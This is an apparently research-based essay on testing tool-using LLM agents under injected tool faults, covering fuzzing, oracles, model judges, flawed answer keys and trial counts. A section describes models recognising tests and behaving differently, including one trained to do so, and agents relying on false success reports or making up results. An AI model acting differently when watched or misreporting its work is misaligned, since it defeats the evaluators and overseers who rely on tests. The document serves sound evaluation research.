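Persistent faults have the opposite effect in MCP-Injector. Most faulted runs had one permanent fault that affected every tool from the first call. About two thirds of these faults were explicit errors, which left the agent with no working tool and often no way to do the task. The scoring then gave little credit for stopping. One agent told the user that it couldn't query a map service and offered to try a different approach, and it scored 0 on every measure. On the outcome scale for the refund agent, that run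 would count as "stopped and disclosed". The 60 per cent drop is good evidence that agents deliver much less when their tools break, but poor evidence of how much harm they do.

Pass rates vary widely with the type of fault, even within one experiment. *AgentCheck* (2026) ran five agent configurations through ten trials of each fault. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten trials when a tool failed to run, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data.

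The injection rate also matters. Only Lewandowska's *Beyond Success Rate*, a workshop paper on models that are now old, tests the same agents at several rates. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fell from 84.5 per cent without faults to 78.2 per cent when a tenth of calls failed and 58.7 per cent when half did.

Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. About half of Gupta's mixed faults altered the data without an error message, yet the agents' performance fell only slightly. In *AgentCheck*, bad data halved the pass rate. Perhaps the fields altered in Gupta's tests seldom affected the final booking. It is also unclear why Mini-SE's performance fell so little in *AgentChaos*, since it differed from the other systems in both design and task. Settling these questions would require running the same agents on the same tasks under two of these protocols, which none of the four studies did.

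### Whether larger models tolerate faults better

Rabanser and colleagues report that robustness generally improves with model size, while Iannillo and colleagues found no such gain. The two groups measured different things. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score averages an agent's tolerance of faults, changed data formats and reworded requests. Most models scored near the maximum on the first two, so the improvement may come mainly from handling reworded requests better.

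Iannillo and colleagues divided each model's score with faults by its score without them. The larger model kept no larger share of its score than the smaller one (estimated difference −0.009, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37), but the interval is so wide that either model could have a moderate advantage. Under faults, the larger model finished 91.1 per cent of its runs and the smaller one 95.6 per cent, though about half of that gap also existed without faults. The larger model also encountered slightly more faults per run, 4.6 against 3.9. When it finished a run, its answers scored higher.

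A stronger model can also appear to tolerate faults by avoiding its tools. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo) compared three OpenAI models in a pilot of 225 runs on simple problems such as splitting a restaurant bill. The reasoning model o3 did best, with 78.7 per cent of runs correct against 64.0 per cent for GPT-4. But whenever an agent got the right answer in a run where a tool was set to hang, it had never called that tool, and a refund agent can't do its job without calling its tools.

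AgentChaos's figures don't support the claim on its page that a system's design, not its model, determines robustness. The claim is based on the ranking of systems being identical across four models. MapCoder does come last with all four, but EvoMAC, another coding system, loses the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2.

Stronger models seem to complete more tasks when tools fail largely because they complete more tasks in general. The evidence that they lose a smaller share of their performance is weak, which fits ToolMaze's finding that recovery improves only slightly with model size.

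### Finding bad inputs that nobody listed

Barton Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So introduced fuzzing in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990). They fed streams of random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed between a quarter and a third of them on every version of Unix they tested. The method required no knowledge of how the programs worked, and a crash was an unmistakable failure.

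Random input is less useful against an agent than against ordinary software, because an agent rarely crashes on nonsense and notices it more easily than subtler errors. In *ChaosLLM*, agents answered correctly in 37 of 45 runs when a tool returned obvious garbage. When the tool returned a slightly altered value, they answered correctly in only 20 of 45 runs and gave a wrong answer without any warning in 24. A fuzzer for agents therefore has to produce plausible errors and use a better test of failure than whether the agent crashes.

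*Grammar-based generation* helps with the first problem. A grammar is a set of rules for building valid inputs. For the order service, the rules might require a response to contain an order number, a currency and a price, with the price written as some digits, a decimal point and two more digits. Software can then build thousands of responses and break one rule in each, by dropping the decimal point, swapping two fields or leaving out the currency.

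Language models can write these rules. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes ChatAFL, which extracts information about a network protocol to help build a grammar, and G2FUZZ, which writes reusable generators for files, such as those in binary formats. A model writes a generator once, and the generator can then produce any number of inputs, so this takes much less model output than asking for each test. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) also focuses on generators rather than single test cases.

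*Property-based testing* helps with the second problem. The tester writes a rule that must hold for every input, and the software searches for a case that breaks it. Two rules for the refund agent might be "no refund exceeds the payment by more than €5" and "no order receives two refunds". The tester doesn't need to know the ideal response to each generated order.

When such a tool finds a violation, it usually simplifies the input step by step until the failure disappears, to show which part caused it. With an agent, each step needs several runs, because one good result may be luck. Rabanser and colleagues suggest stating the pass criterion as a rate, such as success in at least 95 per cent of runs. The shop would want a much stricter criterion for a €1,250 overpayment.

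*Metamorphic testing* compares an agent's results on two related inputs when nobody knows the correct answer to either. Gupta applies it to actions by requiring two wordings of the same request to leave the database in the same state, even if the agent takes different steps. In the refund case, adding a long complaint about the courier shouldn't change the refund, and doubling both the listed price and the recorded payment should double it. An agent that pays €1,250 however the customer words the request passes the first check even if that amount is wrong, so testers still need to check the refund against the payment record.

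Most generated inputs reveal nothing, so many fuzzers use earlier results to guide the search. *ORFuzz* (2025) uses a model's responses to choose new inputs, searching for harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. For agents, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) mentions ToolFuzz, which combines queries written by a language model with fuzzing to test whether an agent's tools are reliable.

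A shop can do something similar with its past incidents. It could start with the price of 1250 and vary the size of the error, the product and the currency, then make further variants of whatever the agent gets wrong. With Strands Agents' toolkit, a tester can run a simple version for a single fault, raising the share of corrupted values from 0 to 100 per cent to find the point at which the agent breaks. Because a guided search is designed to find failures, its failure rate is not an estimate of how often the agent will fail in the shop.

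Automated fuzzing also raises false alarms. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) used mutated prompts to look for behaviour that contradicts a model's documentation. Automated judges flagged 312 possible failures, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. Someone testing a refund agent can avoid many of these false alarms by comparing amounts in the payment system, which requires no judgement, but a person still has to read the agent's messages to find false promises.

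### Why code coverage doesn't carry over

Testers of ordinary software can roughly measure what they have missed using *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. High coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, but a line that no test has run is an obvious gap, and fuzzers can favour inputs that reach new lines.

Coverage still works for an agent's harness, where it can show whether any test has triggered the code that handles a timeout. But the harness may run the same lines whether the agent refunds €12.50 or €1,250. The decision comes from the model's weights, and no branch in the code corresponds to trusting the wrong price.

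Rabanser and colleagues conclude that traditional coverage doesn't apply to agents, whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of combinations of inputs, tool calls and environment states. They suggest counting capabilities, known failure modes or clusters of similar behaviour instead. Each option requires someone to decide what counts as a separate item, and researchers haven't agreed on how, so two testers could report very different coverage for the same thousand runs.

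Until they agree, a supplier can publish a grid of the faults it has tested. The refund agent has four tools, eight of the nine kinds of garbage can appear in a tool's result, and each can be transient, intermittent or permanent. That gives 96 combinations, though some make no sense for some tools. If the supplier writes in each cell how many runs actually met the fault, a buyer can see which faults nobody has tried, such as a stale payment record. A count above zero is less informative than a zero, because a single cell covers errors of different sizes. For example, an agent may catch a price that is 100 times too high but pay one that is 20 per cent too high.

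## What a passed or failed test shows

Suppose the refund agent takes the lost-decimal test and refunds €12.50. The tester records a pass, but the agent may not have caught the error. The price of 1250 may never have reached the agent. The agent may have received it but not needed it, for instance because the refund tool takes the amount straight from the payment system. Or the agent may have ignored its tools and copied the price from the customer's message. The pass supports the supplier's claim only if the agent received 1250, needed a price, and had a good reason to reject this one.

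Such empty passes can distort published results. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs with faults, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Truncation was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84, for example when the tool returned only one row.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes another model that looked robust only because it rarely used its tools. The experiment replaced one value in an agent's first tool call with a wrong one, such as another city in a weather query. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95 per cent of these errors. But in 165 of the 175 test runs it used no tool, so there was nothing to corrupt. The model tended to write a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer without running the tool.

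A failure can mislead too, because even a careful agent will probably pay €1,250 if the payment record contains the same error.

### Whether the agent could have known

To tell a careless failure from an unavoidable one, He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, record when the agent receives information that contradicts the injected value. They call this information *counterevidence*, and it must meet five conditions:

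1. Its source has at least as much authority on the fact as the source of the false value.
2. It concerns the same thing, such as the same order.
3. It concerns the same state or request, not an earlier or later one.
4. It rests on information that the injector has not altered to match the false value.
5. Together with what the agent has already been given, it is enough to contradict the false value.

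For order 4417, a payment record of €12.50 meets all five conditions. One for someone else's phone case fails the second, and one that copies its amounts from the faulty order service fails the fourth.

An agent *adopts* the false value if it acts on it or states it as true. Looking the value up again to check it doesn't count. Let *E* be the step at which the counterevidence is fully visible to the agent, and *S* the first message or action that depends on the affected fact, whether the agent gets the fact right or wrong. Each run then falls into one of three classes:

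- before: *E* comes earlier than *S*
- after: *E* comes later than *S*
- never: no counterevidence appears during the run

The October 2026 study used the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with 30 cases for each of four fault types. The researchers kept a case only if they could show that an agent could reach the counterevidence by a normal route before first use. Each agent faced faults only in tasks it had already solved without them. DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna ran each case up to three times, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 ran it once, for 1,191 runs in total. The table uses only the first run of each case.

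| Fault type | What the injector does | Where the counterevidence is | Before / after / never | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | Moves a return flight to an earlier date | In the same tool result, since the return now precedes the outbound flight | 149 / 0 / 0 | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | Changes the category of a payment | In the same tool result, in the payment's identifier | 150 / 0 / 0 | 89 of 150 |
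| ItemOption | Names a different option for an ordered item | In the product record, once the agent can match it to the item | 40 / 49 / 2 | 47 of 58, without control cases |
| WriteEffect | Suppresses a change to a reservation but reports success | In the reservation, if the agent reads it again | 57 / 27 / 57 | 101 of 141 |

The ReturnDate result is the clearest sign of carelessness. In every run, the agent relied on a return flight that left before the outbound one, although it received both dates together. ItemOption is harder to interpret, because agents accepted the faulty data in 32 of 33 runs where the counterevidence came late and in 15 of 25 where it came in time. In 11 of 89 repeated cases, the same model's runs fell into different classes, so testers have to classify every run separately.

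### The flight change that never happened

WriteEffect resembles the refund agent's false-success test. A customer asks to change a flight, the agent calls the update tool, and the tool reports success without changing anything. The agent can discover this by rereading the reservation. Each count from these runs supports a different claim.

| Count | What happened | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
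| 101 of 141 runs | The agent treated the change as made | A false report of success usually spreads into what agents say or do |
| 44 of those 101 | Counterevidence appeared at some point | In under half of the failures, the agent ever saw that the report was false |
| 17 of those 44 | It appeared before first use | The agent had the evidence in time and relied on the false report anyway |
| 27 of those 44 | It appeared only after first use | The agent checked too late |
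| 57 of the 101 | It never appeared | The agent never checked, although it could have |

None of these rows shows how often agents disregard evidence they already have. The counterevidence came in time in 57 runs, and the agent disregarded it in 17 of them, or 30 per cent. In the other 84 runs, the agent adopted the fault every time.

Agents that check first therefore fail far less often, though they may also be more careful in other ways. To test the effect of the interface, He and colleagues removed a cue that had led agents to read the reservation again. Across 115 pairs of runs, the number in which the agent reread it fell from 61 to 18, and none of those 18 rereadings came in time. The number in which the agent adopted the fault rose from 76 to 115. In another experiment, they altered the reservation record to agree with the false report, and agents adopted the fault in all 56 runs,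 up from 47. Checking the reservation could not have exposed the fault, so those 56 failures are not evidence of carelessness.

The classes also distinguish between agents with identical scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the fault in every run, but V4 Pro never saw the unchanged reservation, while Terra usually read it after relying on the false report. GPT-5.6 Luna read it first in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. A developer could probably help Terra by making it check the reservation earlier, but would first have to get V4 Pro to check it at all.

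A tester who read only the closing messages would judge the agent differently. By the end, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report in 26 of the 27 runs with late counterevidence, but it still endorsed the report in 14 of the 17 runs with timely counterevidence. A late correction also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken. If the refund agent notices the overpayment after the transfer, its final message may be honest, but the shop has still lost €1,237.50.

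### Who decides whether a run failed

All these counts depend on somebody deciding what each agent did. An *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether an outcome was acceptable, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable one. The most common oracles for testing agents are exact checks of the environment state, schema checks, written rules, human reviewers and model judges.

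An exact check compares the final database with the expected one. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks. The official verdict was wrong in 9.8 per cent of runs on τ²-bench's retail tasks, which combine a database check with tests of the agent's wording. It was wrong in 20 per cent of runs on BFCL, which compares tool calls and simulator state with a fixed answer. On two benchmarks with model judges, the error rates were 13.5 and 30.5 per cent. The tasks and agents differed, so these figures are not a precise ranking of the methods.

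Most of the errors in τ²-bench caused an agent to fail after doing the job, but three let an agent pass without doing it. In one of those, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to staff without returning anything. The agent passed because an unchanged database was the correct result according to the benchmark. A state check for the refund agent should therefore confirm that the €12.50 transfer was made, as well as that no €1,250 transfer was.

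Schema checks test only whether data has the right form. In He and colleagues' comparison of automatic methods, the schema check raised no false alarms but missed all 88 runs in which the agent had adopted a fault, because all the injected values were well formed.

Written rules can check an agent's steps as well as its result, but only the steps somebody thought of. The rule checker in *trajectory-judge* applies eight rules, such as "check eligibility before paying". It caught all 200 examples of four kinds of mistake, none of the 100 examples of two other kinds, and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. An extra rule about the order of tool calls caught 50 of the missed mistakes, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed.

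Human review is often the standard for judging the other methods, but people miss defects too. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people read 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found 15 defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common (κ = 0.61). In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelling errors in saved runs agreed less (κ = 0.47). A model's agreement with them was slightly higher (κ = 0.54).

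Reviewers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Gurram's three annotators agreed very closely (0.88 on a similar measure for more than two people), but their reference texts described the task without giving the answer. Their majority verdict conflicted with an exact checker in 18 runs. The tool's output supported the checker in 16 of those runs, and the other two were ambiguous.

### Model judges

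A model judge can read thousands of runs, including free text that no exact check can handle, but its score may reflect a tendency to flag runs whether or not they contain mistakes. In *trajectory-judge*, a judge that was given only the customer's request and the agent's reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of mistakes that had left the reply unchanged. It couldn't have detected these mistakes, and it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. The difference between the flag rates on faulty runs and matching clean runs is therefore more informative than the share of faults flagged. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these mistakes and flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but it still missed most false promises in the reply.

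He et al. tested model judges on 120 faulted runs that human reviewers had labelled. A judge that read the whole run found 56 per cent of the runs in which the agent adopted the fault, and this rose to 83 per cent when the judge also received a description of the fault. But with that description, it also flagged 16 of the 20 runs it judged in which the agent encountered the fault but did not adopt it, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs. The judge seems to have detected the presence of a fault more than the agent's reliance on it.

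Another model-based method, adapted from the diagnostic tool AgentRx, found 93 per cent of adoptions when the counterevidence came in time, 90 per cent when it came late, and 9 per cent when it never appeared. If those rates held, the method would find about 45 of the 101 WriteEffect failures. Most of the failures it missed would be runs in which the agent never checked, so a supplier might wrongly conclude that its agent always checks.

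A judge's findings also have to reach whoever makes the decision. The ordering agent had a built-in judge and an automatic gate that was supposed to catch failures. The gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human review confirmed in one batch of conversations, and none of the 23 defects in another. In a later sample of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the notes had no effect on the gate, which was triggered only by hangs and a few fixed checks. The judge's form offered only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), so the judge filed 113 of 114 notes about baskets and order confirmations under brand voice.

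Judges vary widely in accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judges of phone agents were right in roughly 88 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, but tended to miss changes that don't show on the screen. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jain, Ahmed and others in which judges rejected fewer than a quarter of bad answers.

How reliably a model judges a run depends on the question it is asked as well as on the model. Two judges in Kaynar and colleagues' study agreed only moderately when they sorted runs into kinds of behaviour (κ = 0.58), but closely when they compared each final answer with the known truth (κ = 0.91). Vaghasiya and colleagues use exact checks to settle the facts first. The model then judges only matters such as tone, and it cannot overturn a failed check. On 420 runs of their own benchmark, this method agreed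 with experts 95.5 per cent of the time and never passed a run that the experts had failed.

### How judge errors change a failure rate

Suppose the refund agent completes 1,000 test runs and 20 end badly, a true failure rate of 2 per cent.

| Judge | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Misses 10% of bad runs | 18 | 0 | 1.8% |
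| Misses 10% of bad runs and flags 5% of good ones | 18 | 49 | 6.7% |
| Misses 80% of bad runs | 4 | 0 | 0.4% |

A judge that misses 10 per cent of bad outcomes lowers the reported rate by a tenth, which is a small error next to the effect of a few false alarms. If the judge's error rates are known, a standard formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

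For the third judge, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

The formula fails when the judge flags nothing. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the gate that flagged none of 23 defects leaves no signal to correct, so the formula gives a true rate of zero or less. The formula also treats all bad outcomes alike. If 18 of the 20 bad runs are delayed refunds and two are €1,250 overpayments, a judge that misses only the overpayments still has a detection rate of 90 per cent, and the supplier would report no overpayments. The supplier should measure the judge separately on each outcome that matters, and check payments against the payment system wherever it can.

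*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates measured on one agent don't generally apply to another, because the judge's mistakes can depend on the runs it reads. It proposes auditing a random sample of the new agent's runs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge labels. Both approaches are limited by the quality of the human labels, and a small random sample may contain no overpayments.

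### Wrong answer keys

If the expected answer is wrong, a test gives the wrong verdict even when the comparison is perfect. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe an agent that correctly answered $708 but failed because the answer key listed $1,628, which included cancelled flights. In Gurram's benchmark, 360 of 945 stored answers contradicted the question, often because the software that generated the tasks drew a second random value instead of reusing the one in the question.

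Such errors are widespread. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems of some kind in 25.7 per cent of them, and in 42.2 per cent of those about safety and alignment. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) confirmed seven defects in 34 simulated tools that change data. In one case, the scoring rewarded agents for topping up a suspended phone line and failed them once the tool worked as described.

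Evaluators usually look for benchmark errors by reviewing failed runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave two models the transcript, the airline's policy and the answer key for each failed τ-bench run, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorted 150 recorded failures into agent failures, scoring errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence. Reviewing only failures corrects answer keys that are too strict, but it misses undeserved passes. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) adds that a review of one agent's failures may also miss errors that other agents would expose by failing different tasks.

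A supplier can instead recompute each answer from the original data. For the refund agent, that means taking the amount from the payment record, not from the test file. But if the same person writes both the answer key and the program that checks it, and misreads the refund policy the same way in both, the program will confirm the wrong answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces several errors of this kind.

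### Faults that look artificial

An injected fault may be easier to notice than a real one. If every other price in the test database has two decimals and only the faulty one has none, the agent may react to the format. A real software update would probably have changed all the prices. An injected fault can also be harmless by accident. *When Agentic Executions Fail* avoids this for misdirected calls by sending them only to tools that behave differently from the intended one.

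Kaynar and colleagues reduced the problem by having their agents work with real files and databases. A "permission denied" message came from the operating system because the file really was locked. But the web server was a mock-up, and the injector still produced most of the faults, including the truncated data that caused the most fabrication.

Artificial examples can also make a judge seem more accurate than it is. The injector in *trajectory-judge* changed the amount refunded but kept the original reply, so in 75 runs the amount in the reply differed from the amount refunded. A judge that read the steps could detect the mismatch. When a real agent handled the same kind of request, its reply matched the amount refunded in all 20 refund cases. A judge that does well on injected mistakes like these may therefore do worse on mistakes an agent makes itself.

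Few researchers have checked whether agents behave the same way with simulated tools as with real ones. Gurram ran the same 80 tasks both ways with four OpenAI models. The agents made up results in 13.8 per cent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 per cent with real ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The tasks included no injected faults, so this is only weak evidence that agents treat simulated faults like real ones. Replaying the shop's own past errors gives more convincing evidence, but it covers only the errors that someone noticed.

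### Agents that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it does with real customers. It might check the price more carefully than usual, or assume that no real money is involved and check less carefully.

Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big companies scored highest in its family.

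It is less certain whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39 per cent when it didn't. The two groups may have contained different situations, and in one episode the model suspected a test but still acted unsafely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before, and another that trained a model to act differently whenever it recognised a test. This research mostly concerns dangerous requests and hidden motives. The effect of suspicion on an agent that has just received a wrong price remains largely untested.

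The simplest countermeasure is to read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but this gives only a lower bound on how often it suspects a test, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines this case. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users, but this requires access to the model's internals, which a shop renting a model over the internet doesn't have.

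Testers can make a test look more real by starting from a genuine conversation, deleting the last messages and letting the model continue. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, but the original model's style still affected how real the conversation seemed. A shop can at least measure how recognisable its refund tests are by mixing their transcripts with real refund conversations and asking the model which are tests. If the model does no better than chance when asked directly, it is unlikely to have recognised the tests on its own, assuming it answered honestly.

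## How many trials a claim needs

The number of trials determines which failure rates a result can rule out. Even when every fault reaches the agent and every verdict is correct, a test covers only a small sample of the runs the agent will make. An agent that overpays one time in ten when given a wrong price would still pass 20 such trials in a row about 12 per cent of the time.

### The bound after a clean test

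Let *p* be the probability that a run ends in an excluded outcome, such as a refund more than €5 too high. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *n* of them end acceptably is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When the failure rate *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound after *n* clean trials is therefore roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that control robots, gives exact bounds of 13.9 per cent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. Showing a lower failure rate takes far more trials, especially if some of them fail.

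| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Trials if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 6,290 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 474,000 | About 630,000 |

The last two columns use the same reasoning, but *p* is now the failure rate at which a test would have a 5 per cent chance of producing that many failures or fewer. For a fixed test of 300 runs, the bound is 1.0 per cent with no failures, 1.6 per cent with one and 2.1 per cent with two. One overpayment in 300 runs doesn't refute a claim of "below 1 per cent", but the test no longer supports it.

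The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 gives a bad agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass this procedure about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible, which saves effort, but the calculation then has to account for the repeated checks of the data. Sequential tests do this by setting the stopping rules in advance. *Physical AI* mentions one that cut the number of robot trials by up to 32 per cent.

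A good agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will still fail at least once in 299 runs about a quarter of the time. A supplier who wants a reasonable chance of passing should plan a larger test that allows for a failure or two.

The chance that a claim is true depends partly on how plausible it was before the test, so "95 per cent confidence" doesn't mean a 95 per cent chance that the claim is true. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. It takes 458 clean trials to multiply by ten the odds that the harm rate is 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

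These numbers apply to each claim separately. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing whether agents damage computer networks, calls for a few hundred runs to show a damage rate below 1 per cent under any one combination of conditions. At 299 runs per cell, the refund agent's grid of 96 tool faults would need 28,704 runs.

### Error bars on small tests

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The usual standard error for a pass rate *q* over *n* trials is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). If every trial passes, *q* is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the formula implies certainty even after three trials.

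Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations whose true pass rates they knew. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more accurate in small samples. They consider the exact method used in the table above too cautious on average, but that caution is acceptable in a claim about harm. The choice of method hardly matters when a test produces no failures. A Bayesian who starts by considering all failure rates equally likely needs 298 trials without a failure to claim "below 1 per cent", instead of 299.

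*Physical AI* notes that a difference between 60 and 70 per cent over 20 trials may be noise. Running both sides of a comparison on the same cases helps, because the tester can then use McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the outcomes differ. In the earlier example of 100 orders with and without a lost decimal point, 20 went wrong only with the fault and 4 only without it. If the fault made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 650 such tests.

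### Ten runs of one order are not ten orders

An agent may overpay every time on 1 per cent of orders and never on the rest. If a tester picks 30 orders at random and runs each ten times, there is a 74 per cent chance that all 300 runs will be clean, because the sample contains none of the bad orders. Running 300 different, randomly chosen orders once each would expose the problem about 95 per cent of the time.

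The runs of one order resemble each other, so each repeat adds less information than a new order would. The within-case correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of one task. With *m* runs per case, the design effect is the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance of the average:

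design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For 30 orders run ten times each with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs give about as much information as 300 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 55 independent trials, so the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 3 ÷ 55, or 5.5 per cent.

| Within-case correlation | Independent trials that 300 runs are worth | Approximate bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
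| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 0.93 | 32 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Repeating the same cases more times barely helps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeats of one case can never count for more than 1/ρ independent observations. With ρ = 0.5, 30 orders count for at most 60 trials, and the bound stays at about 5 per cent even after a million runs. In that paper, models rated the same item ten times, and the measured correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Rating an answer is a different task from handling a refund, so those figures only suggest that a high correlation is plausible.

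If a test produces no failures, the tester can't use it to estimate the correlation between repeated runs of the same case, because the results don't vary. The tester has to assume a value or take one from earlier tests that did produce failures. The design effect is also only an approximation when failures are this rare. The safest choice is to count each case once, however often the agent ran it.

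Different cases can be correlated too, for example when they share a template or a product. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks, a design effect of over 9. Events in real use also cluster. When Pan and colleagues analysed how often Waymo's test cars dropped out of autonomous mode, the counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After they corrected for this, a slight apparent decline in the rate was no longer distinguishable from zero.

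Repeats are still useful for measuring how much the agent varies from run to run. Suppose one agent overpays in a tenth of its runs on every order, while another always overpays on the same tenth of the orders. A single run on each of 300 orders would give both about 30 failures. Repeating some of the orders would show the developer whether to look for a general weakness or for something specific to certain orders. It therefore makes sense to run many different cases once and repeat a small selection.

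### Fixing failures and testing again

Suppose 3 of 300 orders end in overpayment. The supplier changes the prompt and reruns the same 300 orders, and all pass. This doesn't support a claim that the overpayment rate is below 1 per cent, because the supplier has adjusted the agent to pass those orders. If the three failures had three different causes, many other rare causes may remain, and 300 fresh orders could easily produce three more failures.

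Later fixes also tend to achieve less, since the most frequent faults show up first. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, cite a program that initially failed on 98 per cent of inputs. Two fixes cut this to 0.26 per cent, but the next three only cut it to 0.08 per cent. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, see no way to rule this out except by observing a long period without failures after the fix. The risk applies strongly to prompts, where one new sentence can change the agent's behaviour on every order.

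The supplier should keep the old cases to check that past failures don't return, but should base the claim on fresh cases from the same source. Even fresh cases can mislead if the supplier tests many versions. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent passes one 299-run test about 5 per cent of the time. If the supplier tests ten versions with that failure rate, each on a new set of cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. A buyer should ask how many versions the supplier tested, as well as how the final one did.

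### From test results to an operating rate

A test with wrong prices measures how often the agent does harm when the price is wrong. The shop also wants to know how often it will do harm overall, which depends on how common each kind of input is:

operating rate = sum over all input classes of (share of requests in the class × harm rate within the class)

The table applies this to invented figures for the shop, where 1 per cent of requests involve garbage.

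| Input class | Share of requests | Harm rate within the class | Harmful runs per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data | 99.0% | 0.01% | 9.9 |
| Price at least ten times too high | 0.4% | 1% | 4 |
| Stale payment record | 0.3% | 5% | 15 |
| False report of success | 0.2% | 10% | 20 |
| Untested kinds of garbage | 0.1% | Unknown | 0 to 100 |
| All requests | 100% | | 49 to 149 |

The untested class makes up only a thousandth of the requests but could account for two thirds of the harm. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a conservative rule for such gaps: assume that the system fails whenever it leaves the conditions the evidence covers. Under this rule, the shop can't claim a failure rate in operation below 0.1 per cent, however well the agent does on everything else. It could lower that limit by testing more kinds of garbage, or by blocking inputs that fit no tested class.

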